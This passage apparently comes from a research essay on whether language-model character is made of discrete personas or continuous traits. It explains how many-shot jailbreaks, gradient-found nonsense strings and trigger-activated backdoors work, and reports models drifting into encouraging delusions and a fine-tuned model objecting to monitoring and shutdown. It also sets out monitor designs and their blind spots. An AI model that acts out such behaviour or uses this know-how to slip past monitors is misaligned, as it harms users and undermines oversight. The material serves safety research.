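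A model with one character can fail this requirement. Suppose each sentence it writes has a one-in-a-billion chance of being harmful, whatever came before. If the model contained a component of weight *w* that wrote only harmful sentences, the probability of a run of harmful sentences would be at least *w*, however long the run. But that probability is 10⁻¹⁸ for two sentences and 10⁻²⁷ for three, and it approaches zero as the run gets longer, so *w* must be zero. No prompt raises the model's rate of harmful sentences above one in a billion. In a test with one-sentence answers, it would look the same as a mixture in which a persistent harmful persona has a weight of 10⁻⁹.

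Real models react to the text before them, so it is unclear whether their harmful behaviour persists. The proof requires less persistence than the definition does, because it uses the harmful component's behaviour only after the prompt constructed for the proof, which is text that this component would itself write. A villain persona that turns polite when asked for a cake recipe would still meet the proof's requirement, but one that tends to apologise after a few villainous sentences might not.

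*The Assistant Axis* describes one conversation in which a harmful character did not last. The first message told Qwen 3 32B to be an information broker who facilitates insider trading, and the model's activations started far from the Assistant. As the user then asked for explanations and how-to guides, the activations returned to the Assistant's normal range. This is evidence of an Assistant basin, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, because ordinary requests are unlike the text a harmful persona would write.

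The evidence must also keep accumulating. Wolf and colleagues allow each sentence to add less than the one before, with the *n*th adding *β*/*n*^*η*, as long as *η* (eta) is below one. With *η* at 0.5, the worked case needs four sentences instead of three. If the evidence shrinks faster, the guarantee can fail. Suppose the first sentence adds at most 5 units and each later one at most half as much as the one before. The total cannot exceed 10, so a persona that starts at one in a billion stays below about one in 45,000 however long the prompt is.

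### Zero weight and limited prompts

If *w* is exactly zero, log 1/*w* is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing, but ordinary post-training is unlikely to reduce *w* to zero. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, point out that methods which only reweight a model's outputs make harmful ones less probable but still possible. They also put filters around several models and found that the rate of harmful output fell as the filters made more queries, then levelled off above zero. They used a keyword rule to identify harmful output, so the remaining rate may partly reflect the rule's mistakes.

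A model can produce harmful text without having a harmful persona. For example, the one-in-a-billion model described above can produce any harmful text but has no persistent harmful component. Developers who want to escape the theorem therefore have to make sure that harmful text does not lead to more harmful text, but they don't have to make all harmful text impossible.

Limiting prompt length could help in theory, since a rarer persona takes longer to bring out. But with *β* at 10, the theorem still guarantees that some prompt of 50 sentences or fewer will work unless *w* is below about 10⁻²¹⁵. The formula gives an upper limit on the length needed, so a shorter prompt may work. A strict limit would also make models much less useful. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) notes that the amount of text some models could read had grown from about 4,000 tokens in early 2023 to a million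 or more.

### The Llama 2 experiments

Wolf and colleagues tested their theory on Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 13B chat. There is no natural way to extract a component from a model, so they used the chat model itself to stand in for the well-behaved component and a copy fine-tuned on disagreeable statements to stand in for the bad one. They estimated *β* at about 20.

They then gave the chat model longer and longer text sampled from the disagreeable copy. Its predictions approached the copy's within about three sentences, and its answers became disagreeable at around the same length. A protective system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. The answers were of two types: some were disagreeable, and others tried to avoid being disagreeable. This split resembles the two peaks expected of separate modes, although a model responding to opinionated statements may simply tend either to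 join in or to object.

The stand-ins weaken this evidence. The researchers had trained the copy on several statements joined together so that its behaviour would last over long texts, which built in the persistence that the theorem requires. The chat model also resisted in one text format but gave way in another. If it contained the copy as a component, it should have moved towards the copy in both formats, unless the formats carried very different amounts of evidence.

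When Wolf and colleagues repeated the test on the model before post-training, *β* was about five times smaller. They suggested, as an open conjecture, that post-training lowers *w* but raises *β*. A more consistent Assistant would almost never write a harmful sentence, so each such sentence would be stronger evidence that a different persona is writing. Suppose post-training reduces *w* from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁹ while *β* rises from 4 to 20. The prompt length given by the formula then falls from 2.1 sentences to 1.2, even though the persona is ten million times rarer.

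### How far can a prompt move a single character?

On the trait-space picture, a jailbreak has to move the model far enough along some scale that it begins to comply with harmful requests. If the model starts at *z*₀, compliance begins at *t*, and a prompt *x* moves the model by Δ(*x*), the jailbreak works when

*z*₀ + Δ(*x*) ≥ *t*.

The risk depends on the distance *t* − *z*₀ and on the largest movement that any permitted prompt can cause. Suppose the distance is 10 and the first harmful example moves the model by 0.5. If every example moves it equally far, twenty are enough. If each moves it only 90% as far as the one before, the total movement stays below 5, however many examples the prompt contains.

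The mixture formula is a special case of the first kind of movement, with log-odds as the scale. In a mixture, Bayes' rule guarantees that evidence adds up as long as the harmful component persists and stays easy to distinguish. The trait-space picture doesn't guarantee that movements add up without limit, so a comparable theorem needs further assumptions about the network.

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) give an example of such assumptions in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*. They treat the input as a point in a continuous space and assume that, near a harmful request, only certain directions affect the model's estimate of how harmful the input is. They then take the direction that most changes whether the model refuses or answers, and remove the part that also changes this estimate. Whatever remains is a "refusal-escape direction".

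In a two-dimensional example, the horizontal axis is the model's estimate of harm, and the gradient of the refusal signal is (3, 4). Removing the horizontal part leaves (0, 4), so a vertical step of 0.1 changes the refusal signal by 0.4 without changing the harm estimate. Eliminating this escape direction would require refusal to depend only on the harm estimate.

They also assume that the network's calculations are smooth in the region, and show that some parts of a standard network then generally contribute to these directions. Under these assumptions, there is a trade-off between safety and usefulness, because other parts must cancel those contributions while still supporting helpful answers. The result applies to very small steps and doesn't establish that they add up to a jailbreak. It also doesn't establish that any actual sentence lies along the direction, because real text moves the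 input in jumps from one token to another.

### Many examples in one prompt

The theorem predicts that jailbreaks work better when the prompt contains a larger amount of harmful text. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) tested this by filling prompts with invented dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful questions. Claude 2.0 resisted 5 such dialogues but regularly gave harmful answers after 256. On yes-or-no questions about malevolent traits, around 128 examples were enough to elicit harmful answers from all five models tested. With the *w* and *ε* of the worked case, each of those examples would supply only 0.19 units of evidence on average, making it about 1.2 times as likely under the harmful persona as otherwise.

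The effect of further examples followed a power law:

−log *P*(harmful answer) = *C* · *n*^(−*a*) + *K*.

Here *n* is the number of examples, *C* sets the starting difficulty, *a* sets the speed of learning and *K* is a constant. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same relationship in Llama-3.1-8B. In the simplest mixture, by contrast, the quantity on the left would fall roughly linearly until the harmful persona became likely, then shrink exponentially. Evidence seems to accumulate more slowly than this mixture predicts, so Bigelow and colleagues discount later examples in their formula.

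Post-training made harmful answers less likely at the start, but didn't slow the rate at which examples made them more likely. This fits equally well with post-training lowering *w* without removing the persona and with a character that starts further from the threshold but moves just as easily. The topic of the examples also mattered. Claude 2.0 helped with deception after examples from a wide range of other topics, but not after examples of discrimination alone. A single persona willing to do anything harmful should have responded to both, so a mixture would need several harmful personas with different vices to explain this result.

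Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, measured activations in two small models as the number of examples rose from 1 to 16. The activations for a fixed harmful question moved steadily, in an almost straight line, from the region of harmful questions towards that of harmless ones. One would expect this gradual movement, without a sudden jump, in a trait space. But the researchers had chosen their axes to separate harmful questions from harmless ones, so the movement may reflect a change in how the models interpreted the question rather than in their character. Rising log-odds of a harmful persona could also produce smooth movement.

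The newer models tested were more resistant, though not immune. After 256 examples, the attack succeeded 10.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3. Conversations that escalated gradually worked far better than 32 ready-made examples. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, they succeeded 57% and 89% of the time on two sets of harmful requests, compared with about 10% for the examples. In the theorem, conversation makes the user's task harder because the Assistant's replies strengthen the Assistant persona. If the Assistant instead concedes a little in each reply, its replies add to the pressure. This is easy to describe as movement in small steps, but a mixture of personas can also explain it, because a partly compliant reply is evidence for a more compliant persona.

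One safe example largely reversed the effect. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023) proves a related theorem in which harmful examples raise the risk and safe ones lower it. By its formula, a model with a harmful weight of 10⁻⁹ might need 24 harmful examples to become almost fully harmful but only 3 safe ones to become almost fully safe. But both counts start from an empty prompt, so they don't explain how one safe example can outweigh dozens of harmful ones already in the prompt.

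The position of the safe example mattered a great deal. Given 32 harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers 63.5% of the time. A refusal placed at the start reduced this to 58.0%, one in the middle to 42.5%, and one after the final question to 4.2%. Scores on harmless tasks hardly changed. Both pictures in their simplest form wrongly imply that position makes no difference, because multiplying odds and adding movements give the same result in any order. The most recent text evidently affects the answer much more than earlier text.

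The theorem's mixture also doesn't include defences outside the model. Anthropic found that fine-tuning Claude to refuse such prompts only delayed the jailbreak, but classifying and modifying prompts before the model read them reduced one attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. So even if a leftover persona leaves the model vulnerable, the whole product may be less vulnerable.

### Persona prompts and hidden triggers

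Su and colleagues tested more directly whether a model's character affects how easily a persona prompt works. They made 100 malicious requests using prompts that matched an evil, flattering or fabricating character, and counted only answers with usable harmful content. The original Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B gave such answers 0% to 1% of the time. After fine-tuning on the matching character, they did so 45% to 81% of the time.

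A mixture model explains this jump easily. Suppose a prompt provides 10 nats of evidence for an evil persona, which multiplies its odds by about 22,000. If the persona starts with a probability of 10⁻⁹, the prompt raises it to about 0.00002. If fine-tuning has already raised the starting probability to 10⁻⁴, the same prompt raises it to 0.69. Without the prompt, the fine-tuned model would still show the persona in only one of every 10,000 conversations. In a trait-space model, the jump happens because fine-tuning moved the character closer to the threshold. The fine-tuned models were compared only with the original models, so a general weakening of refusals could account for part of the increase.

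A second experiment suggests that general weakening is not the full explanation. Su and colleagues trained models on 500 malicious answers to questions marked with a trigger, such as a rare word, and 500 harmless answers to the same questions without it. Without the trigger, the models refused 92% to 97% of malicious requests. With the trigger and a matching persona prompt, they gave usable harmful answers 44% to 95% of the time. Models with older kinds of trigger often began to comply but gave nothing usable.

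In this experiment, a persona did stay hidden until an input triggered it. But the researchers had trained it to appear on cue, so the result doesn't establish that ordinary post-training leaves a similar persona behind. Activations along the evil trait direction also rose steadily with the strength of the evil behaviour, which is consistent with either discrete or continuous structure. Su and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational.

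*Split Personality Training* (2026) did the opposite, adding a separate honest persona to review the main model's answers. In 30 attempts to jailbreak only the main model, the honest persona never approved a harmful answer. An automated tool that targeted the honest persona succeeded after an average of four attempts. If the model had a single character for the entire context, corrupting the main model should have affected the reviewer too. However, 30 failures are consistent with a success rate of up to about 10%. The researchers had also, again, trained the two personas to be separate.

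### Strings that mean nothing

Some jailbreaks don't suggest a character. In 2023, Zou and colleagues used an automated search, guided by a model's gradients, to find strings of apparent nonsense that made open models comply with harmful requests. These strings are hard for the mixture picture to explain, because a villain would be no more likely than the Assistant to write them.

In *The persona selection model*, Marks and colleagues treat the strings as exploiting faults in the network to distort its portrayal of the Assistant. They compare this to changing how a character behaves by getting the author drunk. The search selects strings that make the reply open with agreement. After that opening, the network infers that the Assistant is complying and continues accordingly. The persona account therefore explains the rest of the answer but not its first few words.

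In principle, a mixture could still explain the strings. The theorem depends only on the ratio of two probabilities, and a string that is very improbable under both components could by chance be much less improbable under the harmful one. But then the string should add a fixed amount to the log-odds wherever it appears. Anil and colleagues found that such a string greatly increased harmful answers when the prompt contained no examples, but had a much smaller effect in longer prompts. They suspect that it works only at the position for which the search optimised it. A jailbreak in ordinary language raised the rate of harmful answers at every prompt length. This difference is better explained by the string exploiting a fault in the network than by it providing evidence about a character. A model with such a fault could be jailbroken even if its harmful persona had a weight of exactly zero.

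## Does the Assistant drift or switch during a long conversation?

A model can also leave the Assistant's character when nobody is trying to jailbreak it. In a long conversation about loneliness or machine consciousness, its manner can change so much that it encourages a user's delusions. This could be a drift, in which each message changes the model's character a little, or a switch, in which the model remains the Assistant until something causes it to take on another character.

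### Pushes that fade and pushes that add up

Suppose each message pushes the model 1 unit away from the Assistant. In a smooth space without basins the pushes add up, so 15 messages move it 15 units and 15 opposite messages bring it back. In a basin, the model also slips part of the way back between messages. If it keeps 80% of its displacement *d* from one turn to the next, then

*d*ₜ₊₁ = 0.8 · *d*ₜ + 1,

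and the displacement levels off at 5 units, where the slip back cancels the push. If the edge of the basin is 6 units out, pushes of this size never reach it, however long the conversation lasts. Pushes of 2 units would cross it at the fifth message. If there is a second basin beyond the edge, the model then settles there and stays after the pushing stops.

In that case, the model should change over at one level of pressure and change back at a different one, which physicists call hysteresis. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found it in groups of AI agents that influence one another's opinions. When the researchers added agents with fixed opinions, the group kept its opinion until these agents reached a critical level, then flipped abruptly. That level depended on the direction of the change. If the same test showed hysteresis in a single conversation,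 that would be good evidence of a basin.

### Which conversations move the model

*The Assistant Axis* measured drift in conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems or the nature of AI. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 simulated the users, and the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models from the role study answered them. For each subject, the researchers invented five users with twenty topics each, which gave 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. They tracked the models' average position along the Assistant Axis.

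All three models stayed in the Assistant's usual range during coding and writing conversations. They moved far from that range in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI, whichever model played the user. They moved most when the user asked them to reflect on their own workings, describe their experiences or write in a particular literary voice, or when the user disclosed something painful. Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept them within the usual range.

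The average curves decline gradually, but they would also do so if each conversation switched abruptly at a different turn, so single conversations are more informative. In one, a simulated user came to believe they were developing a theory of AI sentience. Qwen hedged at first, moved away from the Assistant as the user kept objecting, and eventually called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, Llama moved slowly away from the Assistant as a user grew attached to the model, and finally endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. Both look like drift, although the researchers had designed these conversations to produce worrying answers.

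The researchers also tried to predict the model's position from the latest user message alone. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. The latest message therefore seems to largely determine the model's position, since it should have predicted the movement well if each message had added its own push. A long drift may mostly reflect a user whose messages become more intense. Some of the success in predicting position may come simply from distinguishing coding conversations from emotional ones.

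The researchers also tested whether distance from the Assistant predicts harmful answers. They combined 275 roles with 10 harmless questions, then followed each of the 2,750 opening exchanges with 440 harmful questions. The further the first answer was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The character also mattered. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

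Returning to the Assistant's range did not fully restore the Assistant's behaviour either. In the insider-trading conversation described earlier, Qwen's activations were back in that range when the user asked how to get a fake passport, but Qwen refused in only half of the runs.

### An early shift in coding sessions

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 57 real sessions in which people worked with AI agents, mostly on software. At several points they copied the session, asked the model an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was, and discarded the copy so the question could not affect later answers. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how well it matched the Assistant's usual manner.

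In one session tested on 23 models, 17 scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real work than after the filler. In a typical change, a model that normally denied having preferences chose Python.

Across all 57 sessions, the change in manner was already present a tenth of the way through and then declined slightly. Shuffled text and text from unrelated sessions had similar effects. Models seem to change their manner as soon as they read this kind of material, which fits neither a steady drift nor a slow approach to the point where they switch.

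One reminder of about 78 tokens restored the usual answers in nearly all the models. However, the reminder included a statement that the model had no aesthetic preferences, which supplied the answers to some of the questions. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because five judge models gave average changes that differed even in direction, though their rankings of the models were more consistent. When Ding and colleagues added newer models in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points, GPT-6 hardly at all, and Claude Fable 5.1 by an amount in between.

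### Falling back into the Assistant

If the Assistant occupies a basin, a model playing someone else should tend to slip back into it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews studies in which models departed from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, or eventually returned to their default way of responding. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played people whose ADHD traits varied in intensity. Between turns 6 and 18, observers' ratings of the most intense personas fell by 3.5 points, while the personas' ratings of themselves hardly changed. The standard deviation of the observers' ratings rose from 2.49 to 3.87. That could mean some personas fell back to the default and others did not, or that all of them faded at different speeds.

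This fading can be explained without a basin. An instruction at the start of a conversation can lose influence as more text follows it, and a model would return to its default if nothing pushed it elsewhere.

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes a more abrupt case. An agent playing a character called Paul on Discord replied to an ordinary greeting as if Paul were someone else, and denied that it could communicate through Discord. It resumed the character after the user contradicted it once, so the model switched in both directions. This is a single incident, and the paper attributes it to a failure of the privileged instructions that normally tie the persona to the agent, so it may not show much about how models behave when those instructions are working.

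### Three candidate basins

Beckmann and Butlin are most confident about the Assistant basin. They argue that it is sticky because a model leaves it only under conversational pressure. But a model with no basins would also stay where it was until pushed, like a ball on a flat table. If there were instead a single slope toward the Assistant, the model would return from any distance once the pressure stopped. With two basins, small displacements should fade and large ones should last. An experimenter could test this by pushing a model different distances from the Assistant and then switching to neutral messages. The insider-trading conversation comes close to such a test, but its later messages were requests for explanations, which themselves draw out the Assistant.

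Their case for an "evil" basin starts from Soligo and colleagues' finding that models trained on different kinds of bad advice converge, as if moving towards one place. The lack of similarity between medical advice and insecure code, discussed earlier, weakens this argument.

The third candidate is a persona that describes itself as conscious. The philosopher David Chalmers calls it Aura, after receiving many emails from people who believed they had discovered such a being in a chatbot. Beckmann and Butlin connect it to Qwen's conversation about AI sentience, in which the activations stayed in a range far from the Assistant. They also cite Chua and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on 600 short answers claiming consciousness. Afterward, the model's answers also included objections to monitoring and shutdown and a stated desire for more autonomy. As with the Hitler persona, correlated trait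 directions could also explain why these traits changed together.

There is less evidence that Aura is sticky. When the researchers replayed the sentience conversation while keeping the activations near the Assistant, the Aura-like behaviour disappeared. This shows that the position of the activations affects the behaviour, but not whether an unsteered model would remain Aura after the user changed the subject.

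### The way back from a harmful persona

Beckmann and Butlin cite Ududec et al. (2026) as evidence that the evil basin is sticky, meaning that a model which has become evil during a conversation is difficult to steer back. This is the study by Berczi and colleagues, including Ududec. They measured how hard it is to steer a model back only in the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 described earlier, where training had put the Hitler persona into the model's parameters. For personas created by a prompt alone, they found that ordinary Assistant answers slowed the change, but they didn't measure how hard it was to reverse.

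Another experiment by Berczi and colleagues suggests that a prompted persona can be easy to avoid. They put equal numbers of Hitler facts and ordinary AI answers into one prompt, and enclosed only the Hitler facts in tags. When the final question also had tags, the model called itself Hitler almost every time. Without tags, it stayed closer to the Assistant. Moving the tags to the AI answers reversed the pattern, so the format of the final question determined which character replied. However, each question began a separate conversation, so the model never had to leave a character it had been using.

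The format also affected recovery after fine-tuning. In a model trained to become Hitler only when it saw the tags, AI answers with tags reduced the rate of identifying as Hitler from 60% to 0%, while the same kind of answers without tags raised it to 72%. A researcher who used the wrong format could wrongly conclude that the Hitler persona was a deep basin.

A direct test would add harmful examples until the model changed character, then add Assistant answers until it changed back. If the model were a plain mixture of characters, it would change at the same balance of evidence in both directions. With hysteresis, the two points would differ. If every example and answer were equally strong evidence, the model might change when harmful examples outnumbered Assistant answers by eight, but not change back until that lead had fallen to four. The test would have to vary the order of the examples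 and answers, because recent text affects models more than older text and could hide the difference.

### How long a behaviour lasts

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured how much a behaviour persists from one turn to the next. They ran 20-turn conversations and recorded whether each answer showed a certain behaviour, such as refusal. For refusal, they added the probability that a refusal follows a refusal to the probability that a non-refusal follows a non-refusal. If earlier behaviour has no influence, the sum is 1. In their simplest model, where each answer depends only on the previous one, the amount above 1 is the share of the influence that remains after each further turn.

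The average was 1.31 over six datasets, and almost 1.6 for refusal. At 1.6, about a fifth of the influence remains after three turns (0.6³ = 0.22) and less than a tenth after five. This suggests some resistance to change, but the resistance fades much faster than one would expect if the model were trapped in a deep basin.

Some of the persistence also came from the questions, because Simhi and colleagues had placed similar ones next to each other. When they compared Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the same question after different earlier behaviour, the sums were only 1.03 to 1.20. Shuffling the topics removed most of the persistence in all three open models, even though the activations for refusing and not refusing remained as far apart as before. Two states can therefore be well separated inside a network without the model tending to stay in either. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave sums of 0.99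 to 1.40 on tests of factual errors and of sycophancy.

### What carries a persona between turns

A persona might persist because the model infers it again from the text of the conversation, or because the model uses internal records of its earlier answers. These records are keys and values, two lists of numbers that each attention layer stores for every token. When the model processes later tokens, it uses the keys to find relevant information, which the values contain.

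Beckmann and Butlin first examined what happens while the model reads. They replayed the sentience conversation with Qwen 3 32B, holding it near the Assistant only while it wrote. Its position on the axis during the user's messages was almost the same as in the original conversation. They conclude that the model uses the axis to represent the user then, so the character, whether the Assistant or Aura, is not active the whole time.

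They then changed the stored records of an Aura conversation that Qwen had already processed. They shifted the keys and values in layers 32 to 47 by about 15% along the Assistant Axis, but only for the tokens in the model's own answers, and left the text of the conversation unchanged. They asked "who are you?" ten times with the edit and ten times without it. Every answer described the model as a "ghost in the machine" without the edit and as a "language model" with it. On 12 further questions about experience, morality and safety, with ten answers to each, the edit lowered the average Aura score from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9.

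The stored records of Qwen's earlier answers evidently help carry the persona across the user's turns, because the edit should have changed nothing if the persona depended only on the words in the conversation. The score did not fall to zero, so the unedited records or the words may also have contributed. This was a preliminary experiment on one model.

The mechanism would make a persona persist whether character is discrete or continuous. The records could store the weight of an Aura mode or a position on continuous scales, and the edit would change either one. The mechanism is also consistent with the finding that position depends mostly on the latest message. When that message is "Who are you?", it gives little indication of which character should answer, so the model has to rely on its earlier turns.

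Text can also recreate a change in the Assistant's manner after the model's stored activations are gone. Coding agents often compress a long session into a summary, a step called compaction, which discards the stored activations for the removed text. Ding and colleagues examined 169 compactions and found that how far the Assistant was from its usual manner changed by only 0.03 points on average.

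### Models talking to each other

Conversations between models can show where a model tends to end up without a human to direct it. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had seven models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, against copies of themselves and against each other. Ko and Geiping converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers and subtracted the average for its topic, so that the remaining differences depended more on which model was speaking than on the topic.

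When models debated themselves, their replies started in a shared region and then separated into different ones. Runs with neutral roles instead of opposing sides showed the same pattern, and repeated runs ended in similar places. Ko and Geiping call these regions "attractor-like basins". As evidence that they are separate, they divide the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's own final replies. The scores were 1.50 to 4.08, and they treat any score above 1 as separation. But the score equals

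1 + (*W*₂ + *D*²) / *W*₁,

where *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the two spreads and *D* is the distance between the centres. It is therefore above 1 even if the regions coincide. Two identical regions would score 2, and four of the eight models with scores, including one that debated only itself, scored less than that. The diverging paths are better evidence that each model has its own typical endpoint. They don't show that any one model has several basins.

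When different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each debated itself. On a scale where 0 is a model's own usual endpoint and 1 is its partner's, Claude Haiku moved to 0.266 and GPT-4.1 nano to 0.665. This partial movement looks more like a shift in a continuous space than a jump between modes. However, the models also moved far in other directions, and these numbers measure the wording of replies, which may change without a change of character.

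Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out* quotes Anthropic's finding that 90% to 100% of conversations between copies of Claude quickly turned to consciousness or the models' own existence. By turn 30, most had reached themes such as cosmic unity. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. Consciousness was the most common main topic for Sonnet 4 (72%) and Opus 4 (35%). Among newer models, it was "performativity" for Opus 4.6 (46%), the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5 (50%), and uncertainty for Mythos Preview. Where these conversations end up evidently depends on the particular model, and not only on two copies talking to each other.

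Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* offers an explanation without a basin, in which a slight bias towards spiritual subjects accumulates as each copy responds to the other. If each turn strengthened the bias by 10%, it would be about 17 times as strong after 30 turns. Interrupting the copies with a few questions about a spreadsheet could help distinguish the two explanations. If they had settled in a basin, they should soon return to cosmic unity, whereas an accumulated bias would have to build up again.

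## What should a monitor look for under each picture?

Developers can monitor a deployed chatbot by reading samples of its conversations or measuring its activations. If character consists of separate personas, a monitor should identify which one is active, search for rare harmful ones, and raise an alarm when the active persona suddenly changes. If character is a position on continuous scales, the monitor should track each trait over time and alert someone when a measurement crosses a threshold.

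A monitor that flags sudden jumps and one that flags high averages can each miss what the other catches. Suppose a malice score is normally 0, and one monitor flags jumps of 3 or more between turns while the other flags conversation averages above 2. In a 20-turn conversation, a model that switches to a harmful character for two turns, scoring 6 on each, triggers only the first monitor because its average is just 0.6. A model that drifts upward by 0.3 per turn also reaches 6, but it triggers only the second monitor, with an average of 3.15.

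### How many conversations to check

If a harmful mode is active in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, the chance of missing it in *n* randomly chosen conversations is 0.999ⁿ. This falls to 5% when

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994,

so a developer needs about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the mode once. Longer conversations don't help if the mode lasts from beginning to end. Three hundred conversations with ten questions each also produce 3,000 answers, but they include the harmful mode only 26% of the time.

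Now suppose that there is no rare mode, but every conversation has shifted by 0.1 standard deviations on some trait. (The standard deviation measures how much conversations normally differ from one another.) The average of *n* conversations has a standard error of 1/√*n* standard deviations. A test with a 5% false alarm rate has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, which requires

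*n* = (2.80 / 0.1)² ≈ 785.

This assumes the developer already knows the normal average. Estimating it from an earlier version would take about 1,570 conversations from each version.

An average is a poor way to find a rare mode. If the harmful mode scores five standard deviations above the Assistant for malice but appears only 1 time in 1,000, it raises the average by only 0.005 standard deviations.

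| What is wrong | What the monitor checks | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every conversation has shifted by 0.1 standard deviations | The average | 785 |
| 1 conversation in 1,000 is harmful | Each conversation separately | 3,000 |
| 1 conversation in 1,000 is harmful | The average | 314,000 |

For the same reason, a good average score is weak evidence of safety. If the Assistant scores 95 out of 100 for alignment, and the harmful mode scores 5 and appears in one conversation in a thousand, the model's average is 94.91. But a service with a million conversations a day would have a thousand harmful ones.

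The 3,000 figure also assumes a perfect detector. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of normal conversations would produce about 30 false alarms for every 3 real cases. Mahadik and Skapars (2026) note in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* that developers mostly use low-compute probes to decide which cases to send to a more compute-intensive classifier.

Testers need fewer conversations if they choose prompts that favour the harmful mode. A prompt that multiplies the mode's odds by 100 raises its probability from 0.1% to about 9%, so 32 conversations are enough for a 95% chance of seeing it. But such a prompt may only get the model to play a role, and testers can't try every trigger.

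### Reading a trait from the activations

A gauge measures the model's position along a direction. In *Persona vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues extracted trait directions using the kind of contrasting prompts described earlier. Beckmann and Butlin report that Chen's team found directions for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and later for optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour, in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

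According to *The persona selection model*, training data, system prompts and examples of a trait in the conversation all change these readings. A monitor can therefore take a reading after the model processes a prompt and before it generates any text.

Chen's team also used the directions to flag training data before use. The method compares the average reading for a dataset's answers with the average for the model's own answers to the same questions. If the sycophancy reading averages 3 for the dataset's answers and 1 for the model's, training on the dataset will probably make the model more sycophantic. Developers can apply the same comparison to single examples and remove the worst. This screening only covers traits that someone has chosen to measure. It might miss answers expressing unusual aesthetic tastes, which caused misalignment in the experiments described earlier, because such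 answers need not look evil.

The name of a trait direction can also mislead. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), a model fine-tuned on human data moved up 1.5 standard deviations on the evil direction, 2.4 on the impolite one and 1.6 on the humorous one. The model may only have picked up a blunter, more human style. The paper treats the named directions as working measurements, not psychological assessments.

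### Monitoring during training

The most detailed test of continuous gauges comes from Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. The monitor worked as follows:

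1. They extracted a direction for each trait, using five prompts that called for it and five that opposed it, each combined with 30 questions.
2. Every ten steps of fine-tuning, they gave the model 115 neutral prompts and measured how far its average activations had moved along each direction.
3. Using four datasets, they fitted a statistical model that converted the seven movements into a predicted rate of misaligned answers.
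4. The monitor raised an alarm when the predicted rate exceeded 6%.

A further test of the monitor used three other datasets and 468 saved versions of the models, 217 of them dangerous. The monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous versions and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. In 20 of 24 dangerous training runs, the alarm came no later than the misbehaviour.

A single measure would have worked less well. One combination of the seven traits accounted for 78.6% of the variation in how the models moved, but two versions of Llama that had moved almost equally far along it gave misaligned answers at rates of 4.0% and 29.2%. Harmless maths training moved Llama and Gemma in nearly the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but less far. When the researchers updated all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on set, the distance reached its maximum within ten steps and stopped being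 informative. They conclude that the monitor may need to be recalibrated for a new training method.

These results show that continuous gauges are useful, but the results are consistent with both pictures of character. The neutral prompts could miss misalignment that appears only in contexts resembling the bad data. Dubiński and colleagues found this kind of misalignment after mixing good and bad examples.

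Other experiments explain why harmless training can disturb a gauge. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) trained 24 versions of Qwen3-8B to have different traits. A shared "fine-tuned" direction accounted for about half the length of each version's shift in activations. After the researchers removed this shared part, traits that looked like opposites in behaviour, such as caring for humans and acquiring resources, were no more opposed in the activations than random pairs. A monitor should therefore subtract the shift that any fine-tuning would cause.

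The baseline can also move. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when models were fine-tuned on data with no intended preference for any animal, their probabilities of naming particular animals rose and fell irregularly. Probabilities that started higher fluctuated more, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 in two settings. The calculation with 785 conversations depends on a known baseline, so after fine-tuning, a developer would need a comparison run on neutral data to find that baseline.

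### An early warning from the "toxic persona"

Wang and colleagues tested whether internal features can be used to detect misalignment before it appears in behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad data. When only 5% of the data was bad, the "toxic persona" feature became substantially more active, but the misalignment score was still 0%. Misaligned answers appeared only when the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

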